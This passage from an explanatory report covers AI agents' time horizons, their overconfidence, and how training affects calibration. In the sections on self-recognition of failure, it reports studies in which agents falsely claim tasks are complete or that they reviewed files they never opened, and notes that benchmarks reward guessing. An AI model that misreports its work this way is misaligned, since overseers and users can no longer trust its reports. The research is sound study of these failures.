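The same p^n formula applies, with minutes in place of steps. The 50% horizon h is the agent's half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares its probability of success. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

Under the model, the 50% horizon determines all the others. The 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 0.0145 of it, about one-seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have an 80% horizon of a little over three hours and a 99% horizon of nine minutes. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten.

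Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. He also noticed that human success fell more slowly than the model predicts. People in METR's data succeeded about half the time on 90-minute tasks. With a constant hazard, their success rate on 12-hour tasks would be about 6%, but it was above 20%.

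### Hamilton's evidence for a falling hazard

Gus Hamilton tested the assumption with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which engineers and medical researchers use to study how the risk of failure changes with time:

probability of success = 0.5^((t/h)^k).

The shape parameter k determines how the hazard changes during a task. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's. If k is greater than 1, the hazard rises over time, as it does for a machine that wears out. If k is less than 1, the hazard falls, so an agent that has got through the early part of a task is less likely to fail in the next minute than it was at the start.

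Hamilton (2026) found a shape below 1 for every model he tested. The shape was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. More capable models had lower hazard overall, but their shape did not clearly differ from that of weaker models. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted the result and withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis. He was convinced because the shape was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would have been weak evidence, since a more flexible curve always fits somewhat better.

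If an agent's hazard rate falls during a task, the agent succeeds more often than Ord's original model predicts on tasks longer than its 50% horizon, and less often on shorter ones. Its 80% and 99% horizons are therefore shorter than he first calculated.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows a similar pattern outside METR's suite. It estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Under a constant hazard, doubling the task length would square the success rate, reducing it to 21%. The March estimates were 23% for the shorter tasks and 13% for the longer ones, where squaring would give 5%. If the average length doubles between the groups, these figures imply a shape parameter of about 0.44 in October and 0.47 in March.

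A falling hazard doesn't necessarily mean that agents become more careful or better at correcting themselves during a task. METR scores each run as a success or a failure, so Hamilton's curve compares tasks of different lengths and doesn't show when errors occur within a run. Ord had already pointed out in his first essay that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern, even if the hazard were constant within each task. As tasks get longer, more of the successes come from the easy ones. OpenAI's tasks do vary in difficulty, since its agents succeeded on 79% of jobs monitoring the training of a model but only 25% of those writing code for the systems that run models.

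The same caution applies to the human figure of 0.37. Hamilton suggests that people are better at correcting errors, but METR reports that the people in its tests often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. Variation in skill between people would also lower the figure. The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't establish that humans recover from mistakes better than agents do.

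### The example of Claude Opus 4.5

On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The ratio is 0.09, far below the 0.32 that a constant hazard predicts. Under a Weibull curve the ratio is 0.32^(1/k), so the shape that gives 0.09 is

k = ln(0.32)/ln(0.09), or about 0.48 with unrounded figures.

The table compares this curve with three others that have the same 50% horizon. The waiting times assume that every horizon doubles every four months, which is close to the doubling time of about 129 days in METR's fit for models since 2023, according to Metavert. The 99% figures and all the waiting times are illustrations that go beyond the data.

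| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Wait until the 80% horizon reaches 4 h 49 min | Wait until the 99% horizon reaches 4 h 49 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 1 h 33 min | 4 min | 7 months | 2 years |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 44 min | 15 seconds | 11 months | 3.4 years |
| Weibull, k = 0.48 | 27 min | 2.5 seconds | 14 months | 4.3 years |
| METR's S-shaped curve | 27 min | 7 seconds | 14 months | 3.8 years |

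The 99% estimates range from a few seconds to four minutes entirely because of the choice of curve. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and METR's curve for seven others, because the two are almost identical in the middle, where most of the data are. They differ at high success rates. In Ord's example, based on Hamilton's fits, the 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's.

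Extrapolating so far can give absurd answers. With the human shape of 0.37 and a 50% horizon of an hour and a half, the formula puts the human 99% horizon at about 0.06 seconds, but skilled people can do longer tasks than that with 99% reliability. The values in seconds for Opus 4.5 are no more trustworthy.

METR does not publish 99% horizons. It estimates that measuring them would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of errors in the test, even a perfect agent would score only 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

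The 80% horizon is better grounded but still fragile. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR fits a curve with only two adjustable numbers, which can't fit the top and bottom separately, so better results on very hard tasks can lower the 80% horizon. Occasional failures on very easy tasks also flatten the whole curve. METR demonstrated this by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

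Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a shape closer to that of humans because the gap between its two horizons is wide. Hamilton's direct fit instead gave it a shape similar to other agents', and Ord suspects that the results for a single model are too noisy to explain the difference. The value of 0.48 comes from two points on METR's fitted curve, so it describes the reported gap and isn't a separate measurement of the agent.

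### Is the lag only a delay?

If the 50% and 80% horizons (the task lengths at which agents succeed 50% and 80% of the time) grow at the same rate, reliability lags capability by a fixed interval. With a tenfold gap and one doubling every four months, the 80% horizon would reach today's 50% horizon after 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months. Agents would then succeed 80% of the time on tasks of a length they complete half the time today.

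METR's longer-run data support this. In its original study, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213, a difference far smaller than the margin of error. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. Hamilton's results are also consistent with this. If newer models stretch the curve without changing its shape, the horizons at every success rate grow by the same factor.

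METR also tried a version of its curve with the same steepness for all models, which fixes the ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons. This version predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than the alternatives, including the usual version, which fits a separate steepness for each model. With the shared steepness, the 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 is 0.19 of its 50% horizon, compared with 0.10 in the usual version. The delay would then be about nine or ten months, and part of the apparent tenfold gap would be an artifact of fitting each model separately.

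In METR's published figures, the 50% and 80% horizons have risen less evenly for recent models. GPT-5, which METR measured in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong discussion thread. Opus 4.5, which METR added to its chart in December, had a 50% horizon more than twice as long as GPT-5's, but its 80% horizon was only two minutes longer. Both horizons were about 2.5 times longer again for Opus 4.6, though METR had changed its task suite and corrected a fault in its method in the meantime. A jump at one success rate and a pause at the other could easily be noise, so results from these three models aren't enough to tell whether the delay is growing.

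The delay may also depend on how long the horizons already are. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 of METR's tasks and 26 models with a more flexible curve. For AI systems, difficulty hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, but it rose steadily after that. Extending a horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. Opus 4.5's gap, from 27 minutes to 4 hours 49 minutes, covers almost exactly the harder range. A delay estimated from a period when horizons were crossing the easier range would be too short.

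Evidence from real work is mixed. OpenAI's agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October 2026 (35%) than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March (23%). So in seven months they more than made up for a doubling in task length, as the delay argument predicts. But Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart suggest. If so, the 80% horizon isn't keeping up with the assumed four-month doubling where companies use agents. In the same data, OpenAI's 50% horizon is at most a few hours, well below METR's February figure for Opus 4.6 on cleaner and easily checked tasks.

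A separate objection is that a fixed success rate is an unfair standard, because people also fail more often on long tasks. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a post on LessWrong, argues for comparing agents with the human success rate at each task length. On this measure, agents could reach human level sooner than the 80% horizon suggests. This is a reasonable test of whether an agent could replace a person. It is less useful for deciding whether to check the agent's work, because an error does the same harm even if a person might also have made it.

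### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led the development of Tesla's self-driving software, calls the process of turning a working demo into a reliable product a "march of nines". In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said a system that works 90% of the time has only its first nine, and each additional nine takes about the same work.

This still fits the delay argument. For a task much shorter than the 50% horizon, the Weibull formula gives a failure rate of roughly 0.69 × (t/h)^k, where t is the task's length, h is the horizon and k is the shape parameter. Each doubling of the horizon therefore divides the failure rate by 2^k. If horizons keep doubling every four months, each additional nine of reliability on a fixed job, meaning a tenfold cut in failures, takes the same amount of time. That is about 13 months under a constant hazard (k = 1), 22 months with a shape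 of 0.6, and 28 months with a shape of 0.48. These figures are also extrapolations. Ord originally estimated about two years per nine, assuming a constant hazard and a doubling time of seven months.

Whether the lag counts as "only a delay" therefore depends on how reliable the agent must be for a given job. With a shape parameter of 0.48 and horizons that double every four months, the 99.9% horizon would take over six years to reach today's 50% horizon.

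All these waits assume that failures keep getting rarer as horizons grow, but some may not. One alternative curve that METR tried caps success at 99.5% however easy the task, to allow for occasional failures on trivial work. It predicted unseen results about as well as the standard curve. If the cap were real, agents would never reach 99.9% reliability on any task, however many times their horizons doubled. GPT-5 made roughly one mistake in 10,000 steps on the addition task, which suggests that the cap doesn't apply to purely mechanical steps. But METR's suite contains too few tasks to show whether longer work has such a limit.

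## How well agents predict and recognise their own failures

Occasional failures are easier to manage if the agent can tell which runs they affect. It could predict before starting that a task is beyond it, notice midway that the work is going wrong, while someone can still step in, or recognize a wrong result before anyone uses it. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 found overconfidence at all three stages. Discrimination, the ability to tell successes from failures, varied more, from near chance for agents reviewing software changes to fairly good for agents that had finished a long web search.

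### One set of tasks, three points in time

Kaddour and colleagues tested all three abilities on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to existing software projects. The average solution changes 107 lines across about four files, and automated tests check whether each solution works. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27% and Gemini 3 Pro solved 22%.

A separate agent, built on the same model as the coding agent, estimated the probability of success. It could read the project's files but not the test results. Before the attempt, it had only the project and the task description. During the attempt, it read the record of the work 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch (the set of code changes). In a variant of this final review, the researchers told the agent to search for bugs before giving its estimate.

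| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Actual success rate** | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| **Average confidence** | | | |
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Standard review afterwards | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Review after a bug search | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| **AUROC** (0.5 is chance) | | | |
| Before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Standard review afterwards | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
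| Review after a bug search | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| **Expected calibration error** | | | |
| Before the work | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| Standard review afterwards | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Review after a bug search | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

### Predicting failure before the work starts

Before the work began, Gemini 3 Pro's estimates of its chance of success averaged 99%, so they barely distinguished one task from another. The other two models' estimates ranked the tasks somewhat better than chance, but implied about twice as many successes as the models achieved.

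Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found the same pattern on simpler work. They asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to predict whether they could solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks, then separately tested whether they could. The instructions warned that failing a task after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. Every model still overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to solve them.

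Newer and larger models were not generally better at predicting their own success. Anthropic's Claude models were an exception, as their overconfidence fell steadily with rising general capability and their discrimination also appeared to improve. Even so, most Claude models discriminated less well than several of the GPT and Llama models. The researchers had to turn reasoning off because a model could otherwise have solved the whole task while making its estimate, so the results don't show how well reasoning models predict their success when they have time to think.

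### Acting on inflated estimates

Overconfidence leads to bad decisions when failure is penalised. In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model a series of nine Python tasks as paid contracts. The model earned a dollar for a correct solution and lost a dollar for a wrong one. It could decline any contract, and the researchers told it the result of each one it accepted before offering the next.

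The researchers chose the tasks so that each model had a 50% chance of solving any one of them. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while perfect prediction would earn 50 cents per contract.

If the chance of success is p, the expected profit from accepting is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1 dollars. Suppose the true chance is 40% but the model estimates 70%. At that estimate, accepting has an expected profit of 40 cents and is a reasonable choice, but it actually loses 20 cents on average.

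The models' choices fitted this description. For each level of profit or loss so far, the researchers found the confidence threshold that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones, and these thresholds matched nearly all the decisions. The researchers also calculated how much each model seemed to value money, and found that it always valued more money above less, as a rational decision-maker would. This result adds little evidence, because their formula produces it for any thresholds between 0 and 100%. The evidence that the models chose roughly rationally given their estimates therefore comes from the consistent thresholds, which also suggest that a model's stated confidence is related to what it does.

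Experience helped some models. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior and earned almost nothing. All the models kept predicting success more than half the time, even after failing half the time. The models that earned more, mainly the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, did so by declining more contracts. They became only slightly better at predicting which ones they would fail.

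### Noticing failure midway

In the SWE-bench Pro experiment, confidence fell between the first and last checkpoints, from 67% to 47% for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 87% to 67% for Gemini 3 Pro, and from 58% to 17% for Opus 4.5. The drop doesn't show that agents were noticing their mistakes, because it was about as large on tasks they went on to solve as on tasks they failed. For Opus 4.5, it was slightly larger on the successes (46 points against 38). Stopping runs when confidence fell would therefore have ended some that were going to succeed.

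In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues had ten models attempt 499 software repairs from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified and estimate their chance of success after every tool call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. At first, the Sonnet models' confidence rose fastest on the tasks they would solve, which improved their discrimination (how well their estimates separated successes from failures). Later it also rose on the tasks they would fail, and discrimination dropped below its starting level. Models with reasoning turned on did no better than the others.

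Barkan's agents rated their own unfinished work, while Kaddour's estimates came from a separate agent. That agent was told to look for signs of confusion, which may have made it more pessimistic. Neither team tested this explanation.

Midway confidence is also a poor guide to the outcome in web research. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested five open models on 646 difficult questions, with eight runs per question. The agents gave a confidence score at every step. The average AUROC of these scores was about 0.60 halfway through a run and still below 0.70 at the 90% point, then jumped to 0.85 at the end.

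The researchers trace this to changes of direction, because confidence midway through a run often refers to a line of search that the agent later drops. On one of the three question sets, 87% of runs contained at least one abandoned line of search, and the average was 8.5 per run. One question asked for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent's confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches, but the fourth, which combined two of the clues, led it to the right person, and it finished at 95%. A rule that stopped runs at 55% would have ended this one just before it succeeded.

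Confidence midway through a task was more useful in command-line work, where early actions change files and limit what the agent can do next. Confidence estimates from three of the same models had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78 halfway through 89 such tasks.

### Recognizing failure afterwards

In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, all three models were slightly worse at telling successes from failures when they reviewed the finished patch than when they had seen only the task, even though the patch gave them more information. The standard reviewers put the chance of success at 70% or higher for 72% of the patches that failed.

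The AUROC values are imprecise because there were only 100 tasks, and as few as 22 successes for one model. The 95% interval for GPT-5.2-Codex runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 afterwards. For Opus 4.5, it runs from 0.49 to 0.78 before and from 0.42 to 0.67 afterwards. The intervals overlap too much to establish that seeing a patch makes an agent's judgment worse. But even the upper ends of the intervals for the standard review are too low for an agent's approval to replace a check.

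At all three stages in the table, all three models' estimates had worse Brier scores than a constant estimate would have had. If GPT-5.2-Codex had given its overall success rate of 35% for every patch, its Brier score would have been 0.23. Its actual scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.40, where lower is better. A company with a record of an agent's past results could therefore have made better estimates without asking the agent.

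### Does a bug search provide real information?

The instruction to look for bugs reduced calibration error for all three models. The search might have exposed flaws in the bad patches, or it might just have made the reviewer more pessimistic about every patch. Since the models were far too confident, subtracting 15 points from every estimate would also improve calibration, without changing how the patches rank.

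To separate these effects, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far confidence fell on successful and failed patches.

| | Average fall on successful patches | Average fall on failed patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

For GPT-5.2-Codex, the bug search lowered confidence almost uniformly, so it provided no useful signal. Platt scaling, a standard statistical correction that converts stated confidence into the success rate that usually goes with it, reduced the calibration error of the ordinary review to 0.01, while the bug search only reached 0.30. Even that near-perfect calibration would not help sort the patches, because the correction leaves their ranking unchanged.

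Gemini 3 Pro's and Opus 4.5's confidence fell more on the failed patches, so the search seems to have given them some information, but the differences could be due to chance (p = 0.18 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.09 for Opus 4.5). The search also cost more, about 52 cents per patch compared with 23 cents for a standard review.

Models asked for a second opinion often make the same misjudgment, so agreement between them was weak evidence that a patch would work. Before the work began, all three models predicted the same outcome on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. With the bug search, they agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right in 38% of those cases.

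### Why a finished product can mislead its reviewer

A patch can fail because of something it leaves out. In one task, the coding agent had to make Open Library, an online book catalog, return an extra identifier in its search results. Its patch added the identifier to the list of fields to fetch. The standard reviewer saw a small, sensible change and gave it 85% confidence. The reviewer looking for bugs followed the data further and found that another function would still drop the identifier from the output. It gave the patch 25% confidence, and the patch failed.

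Seeing a finished patch can also lead a reviewer to overlook a doubt that was obvious at the start. Before another task, a change to a web browser's dark mode, the agent gave itself a 45% chance of success. It said the main risk was not knowing the exact name of a setting without an outside reference. After reading the completed patch, the reviewer raised the estimate to 82% because the logic seemed sound, but that patch also failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution draws the reviewer's attention away from how hard the task was.

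Agents may also miss failures in their finished work because they have often already fixed the errors they can see. Suppose that 40 of 100 drafts are right, and an agent's own check passes all of those but catches only half of the 60 wrong ones. If the agent rewrites the rejected drafts until they all pass, and its rewrites are right as often as its first drafts, about 57 of the 100 finished results will be right. Running the same check again will find none of the remaining errors, because every result has already passed it, so a useful review needs a different check or new evidence.

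In a smaller comparison on 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro were each overconfident about both their own patches and the other's, so favoritism toward a model's own work does not explain the overconfidence. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro's patches, but Gemini 3 Pro also rated GPT-5.2-Codex's patches higher than its own.

Confident wording can also mislead reviewers. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed customer-service runs. In 45% of the airline failures and 47% of the retail failures, the agent's last message claimed that it had completed the job. Advani then asked five models to judge whether agents had succeeded. None reached an AUROC above 0.65 at separating false claims of success from true ones, even when given the full task requirements. The judges gave higher scores to runs that ended with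 phrases such as "successfully updated", regardless of what had happened in the database.

False claims of success made up only 3% of failures in telecom support, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Telecom tasks differ from airline and retail tasks in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole difference in this share to the customer's ability to check.

### Incomplete work reported as complete

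Some false reports contradict information that the agent already has. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review collections of documents or code small enough for each model to read in full. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80% of those runs, the agent either claimed a full review in its final report or failed to mention the gap there. The share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

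Agents that falsely claimed to have read everything missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Each agent's own record showed which files it had opened, so it could have reported this accurately without judging the quality of its work. The researchers designed the tasks to bring out false claims, so these rates don't apply to agents' work in general.

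The rate is lower in ordinary use but still substantial. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real sessions with programmers and found that 37% contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence in the agent's records. In a separate set of claims that agents had withdrawn after a user objected, most overstated success. One agent announced that it had fixed a database problem, but its new code discarded every command meant to create the missing tables. The user restarted the server and got the same errors.

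Yang and colleagues also built a checker that uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the earlier record of the work. It scored 93% on a measure that penalises both missed problems and false alarms. GPT-6 Astra scored about 80% when it was given the same record and simply asked to find unfaithful claims. So the record often contains enough evidence to expose a false report, if the checker looks for it systematically.

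These two studies examined what agents wrote about their work and did not collect probability estimates. An agent that omits a gap from its report might still give low confidence if asked.

### Why some benchmarks show better self-knowledge

The Princeton study found much smaller calibration errors on GAIA's web questions than Kaddour's team found on software patches. Differences like this come partly from how often agents succeed, since the same high confidence is closer to the actual success rate on tasks an agent usually solves.

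But success rates can't explain the whole difference. GPT-5.2 answered 33% of the GAIA questions correctly, close to GPT-5.2-Codex's 35% on SWE-bench Pro. Yet GPT-5.2 had a calibration error of 0.19 and an AUROC of 0.80 on GAIA, compared with 0.42 and 0.58 for the standard review of patches. The comparison is rough because the models are not identical and the GAIA agent rated its own run. Still, the tasks probably provide different evidence of failure. An agent that can't find an answer on the web has a record of its failed searches, while a wrong patch can look as complete as a right one.

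Coding agents can also recognise their own failures better when they have more evidence. In Li, Yu and colleagues' command-line tasks, agents saw the output of the commands they ran, and their final confidence had an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.87. The reviewers in Kaddour's experiment could not see any test results, so their near-chance scores may not apply to agents that can test their work.

*Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of research on self-monitoring, reports that smaller models are overconfident on most kinds of task, while larger ones are overconfident mainly on difficult tasks. SWE-bench Pro was difficult for all three models in Kaddour's experiment.

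Some agents did well on only one of the two measures. The web agents in *Last Step Matters* were good at ranking their finished answers, but their confidence averaged 65% and their calibration error was 0.34. Treating any final confidence below 90% as a warning caught 76% of the failures, and 88% of the warnings were correct. Users of such an agent can rely on the ranking more than on the percentage.

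A high AUROC may also come more from knowing which tasks are hard than from telling which runs fail. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) separates these two abilities, which a single score for all tasks combines. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on easy tasks and 30% of the time on an equal number of hard ones, and gives those percentages as its confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, and its overall AUROC is 0.81, but its confidence is the same for every run of a given task, so it can't show which of those runs failed. Knowing which tasks are hard is enough if an agent always fails the same ones, but it is much less useful if the result changes from run to run.

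A model's stated confidence may also leave out information the model has. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) found that the internal calculations of small open models predicted success more accurately than their visible output did.

### Models from mid-2026

In an experiment in *AgentTime* (2026), agents predicted their scores on the hidden tests of ProgramBench, a coding benchmark. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by an average of 20 percentage points, and their predictions had little relation to how well they did on each task. GPT-5.6 Sol also consistently overestimated its scores, sometimes predicting more than 90% for runs that scored below 50%.

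Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its score, often by more than 10 points. This fits the decline in overconfidence that Barkan's team saw among earlier Claude models. But on one especially difficult program, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both predicted scores of about 70%, even though they recognized that the work had gone badly. They scored 7% and 14.5%, respectively.

None of these studies tested whether GPT-6 Astra can predict its own failures. Its results from checking other agents' reports don't show whether it can, because it had a full record to work from and was not judging its own work.

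### Comparison with people

People also misjudge their own performance, so agents' overconfidence doesn't by itself make them worse than human workers. Barkan and colleagues had no human comparison group because paying people to do the long coding tasks would have been too expensive. They cite a 2025 study by Cash and colleagues that compared people and models on trivia and on interpreting hand-drawn pictures. The models were usually about as good as people, or better, at predicting which of their own answers would be right.

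*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) compared models' confidence with earlier psychological data on people. According to a summary by Barkan's team, the models' calibration depended less on question difficulty than people's did. In both this study and the Barkan team's own, many models were more overconfident after answering than before. On hard questions, asking models to estimate their confidence without answering reduced the overconfidence.

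These comparisons used short questions, and the people were not professionals checking their own work, so the results can't show whether a programmer would recognize more failures in a finished patch than an agent does. Barkan's team note that a small fraction of people are quite well calibrated, so average human performance may also be too low a standard.

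## How training produces overconfidence, and what reduces it

In the first stage of training, a language model does best by giving every possible next word its true probability. Later stages mostly reward answers that people prefer or that an automatic check accepts, and a model can produce such answers without learning how likely it is to be wrong. This may help explain why the agents in Kaddour's and Barkan's experiments were so confident in code that didn't work. Other kinds of reward reduce the problem, though most published experiments with them use small models.

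### Next-word prediction rewards accurate probabilities

In the first stage, pretraining, a model reads a huge amount of text and predicts each next word. Training tries to reduce its loss, which for each word is −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. Suppose a phrase continues with "Monday" 70% of the time and "Tuesday" 30% of the time. If the model gives "Monday" a probability of q, its average loss is

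−0.7 ln(q) − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

The loss is 0.61 when q is 0.7, 0.76 when q is 0.9, and 1.39 when q is 0.99. It is lowest when q matches the true 70%. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule, and the Brier score is another example.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends this reasoning to whole texts. If a model gives too much probability to a group of texts, scaling that probability down will reduce the model's loss, so a well-trained model should have little of this error left.

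The best-known evidence is a pair of charts in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probabilities for the options A to D closely matched how often each was right. After reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and learns to repeat those that earn a high reward, the match was much worse. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found good calibration even in pretrained models with a billion parameters or fewer.

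### A calibrated model can still invent facts

Suppose someone asks a pretrained model for the birthday of a person whose birthday never appears in its training text. The best the model can do is spread its probability evenly over all 365 days. If it then answers with a single date, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. The model's internal probability for that date was accurate, at about 0.3%, but the reader sees only the date.

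Kalai and colleagues prove a rough lower limit for errors of this kind. For facts that follow no pattern, a calibrated pretrained model's error rate should be at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear once can be used to estimate how many the data missed altogether, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Models rarely make such errors about national capitals, which appear many times.

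In this proof, calibration means that the model produces texts about as often as they occur in its training data. To avoid inventing birthdays, a model would have to write "I don't know" more often than the training data does, which would make it badly calibrated in this sense but leave its user better off. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper, stresses that invented answers are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

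### What later training changes

After pretraining, developers usually teach a model to imitate good example answers. This supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, so it still rewards accurate probabilities. People then compare pairs of answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Models that reason at length also go through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming.

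A reward for right answers affects probabilities quite differently from the pretraining loss. Suppose the evidence leaves a 70% chance that the answer to a question is A and a 30% chance that it is B. A model that writes A with probability q, and earns one point when it is right, has an expected reward of

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q.

This keeps rising until q reaches 1, so the model learns to write A every time. Always choosing the likelier answer is sensible, but the model's 100% probability of writing A no longer reflects the 70% chance that A is right. Training on preferences can have a similar effect if people consistently favor one kind of answer. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model, which weakens the effect.

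Comparisons of related models fit this account. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* tested three versions of the open model Mistral-7B. The pretrained version and the one with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the one with additional preference training through direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also found that calibration was worst after DPO among the methods it compared, and that a further round of fine-tuning aimed at calibration improved it.

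Developers can also correct the probabilities after training. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used a small pretrained model to adjust GPT-4o's confidence, which cut its expected calibration error from 21% to 7%.

But later training doesn't always make calibration worse. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) compared pretrained Qwen3 models with their fully trained versions. The fully trained versions had lower calibration error and higher AUROC at every model size and with all three ways of estimating confidence in the study.

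Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure confidence. A pretrained model can assign well-calibrated probabilities to words and still be poor at stating its chance of being right as a percentage. For instance, the pretrained version of Qwen2.5-7B had a calibration error of 0.53 when researchers asked it to state its confidence on questions about a set of paragraphs. A model may therefore still have to learn to report its confidence after pretraining.

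### Why guessing pays

Later training also aims to reduce invented answers and removes many of them, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the rest persist because of how the field grades its models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore has an expected score of 0.1, while abstaining scores 0, so even an unlikely guess is worth making.

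Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first abstains on the remaining 40 and scores 60. The second guesses on those 40 and gets four right, so it ranks higher on a leaderboard with a score of 64, even though it also gives 36 wrong answers.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question in SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but it also answered slightly fewer questions correctly.

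Kalai and colleagues (2025) checked ten popular benchmarks. Nine graded each answer as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit. One of the nine was SWE-bench, where a software patch either passes the tests or fails them. An agent that says it can't complete a repair scores the same as one that submits a broken patch and claims success.

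Benchmark scores can influence a model even if it never trains on the benchmark questions, because developers use them to choose data, training methods and the version to release. A change that makes a model abstain more will usually lower its accuracy, so a developer who looks mainly at accuracy is likely to reject the change.

The argument establishes that the incentive exists, but not how much of models' overconfidence it causes. Neither paper compares a model trained under ordinary scoring with one trained under a penalty. Barkan's team also found that overconfidence fell steadily from one Claude model to the next, which suggests that a developer can reduce it while most benchmarks still reward guessing.

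### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks penalize wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence above which the model should answer. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t.

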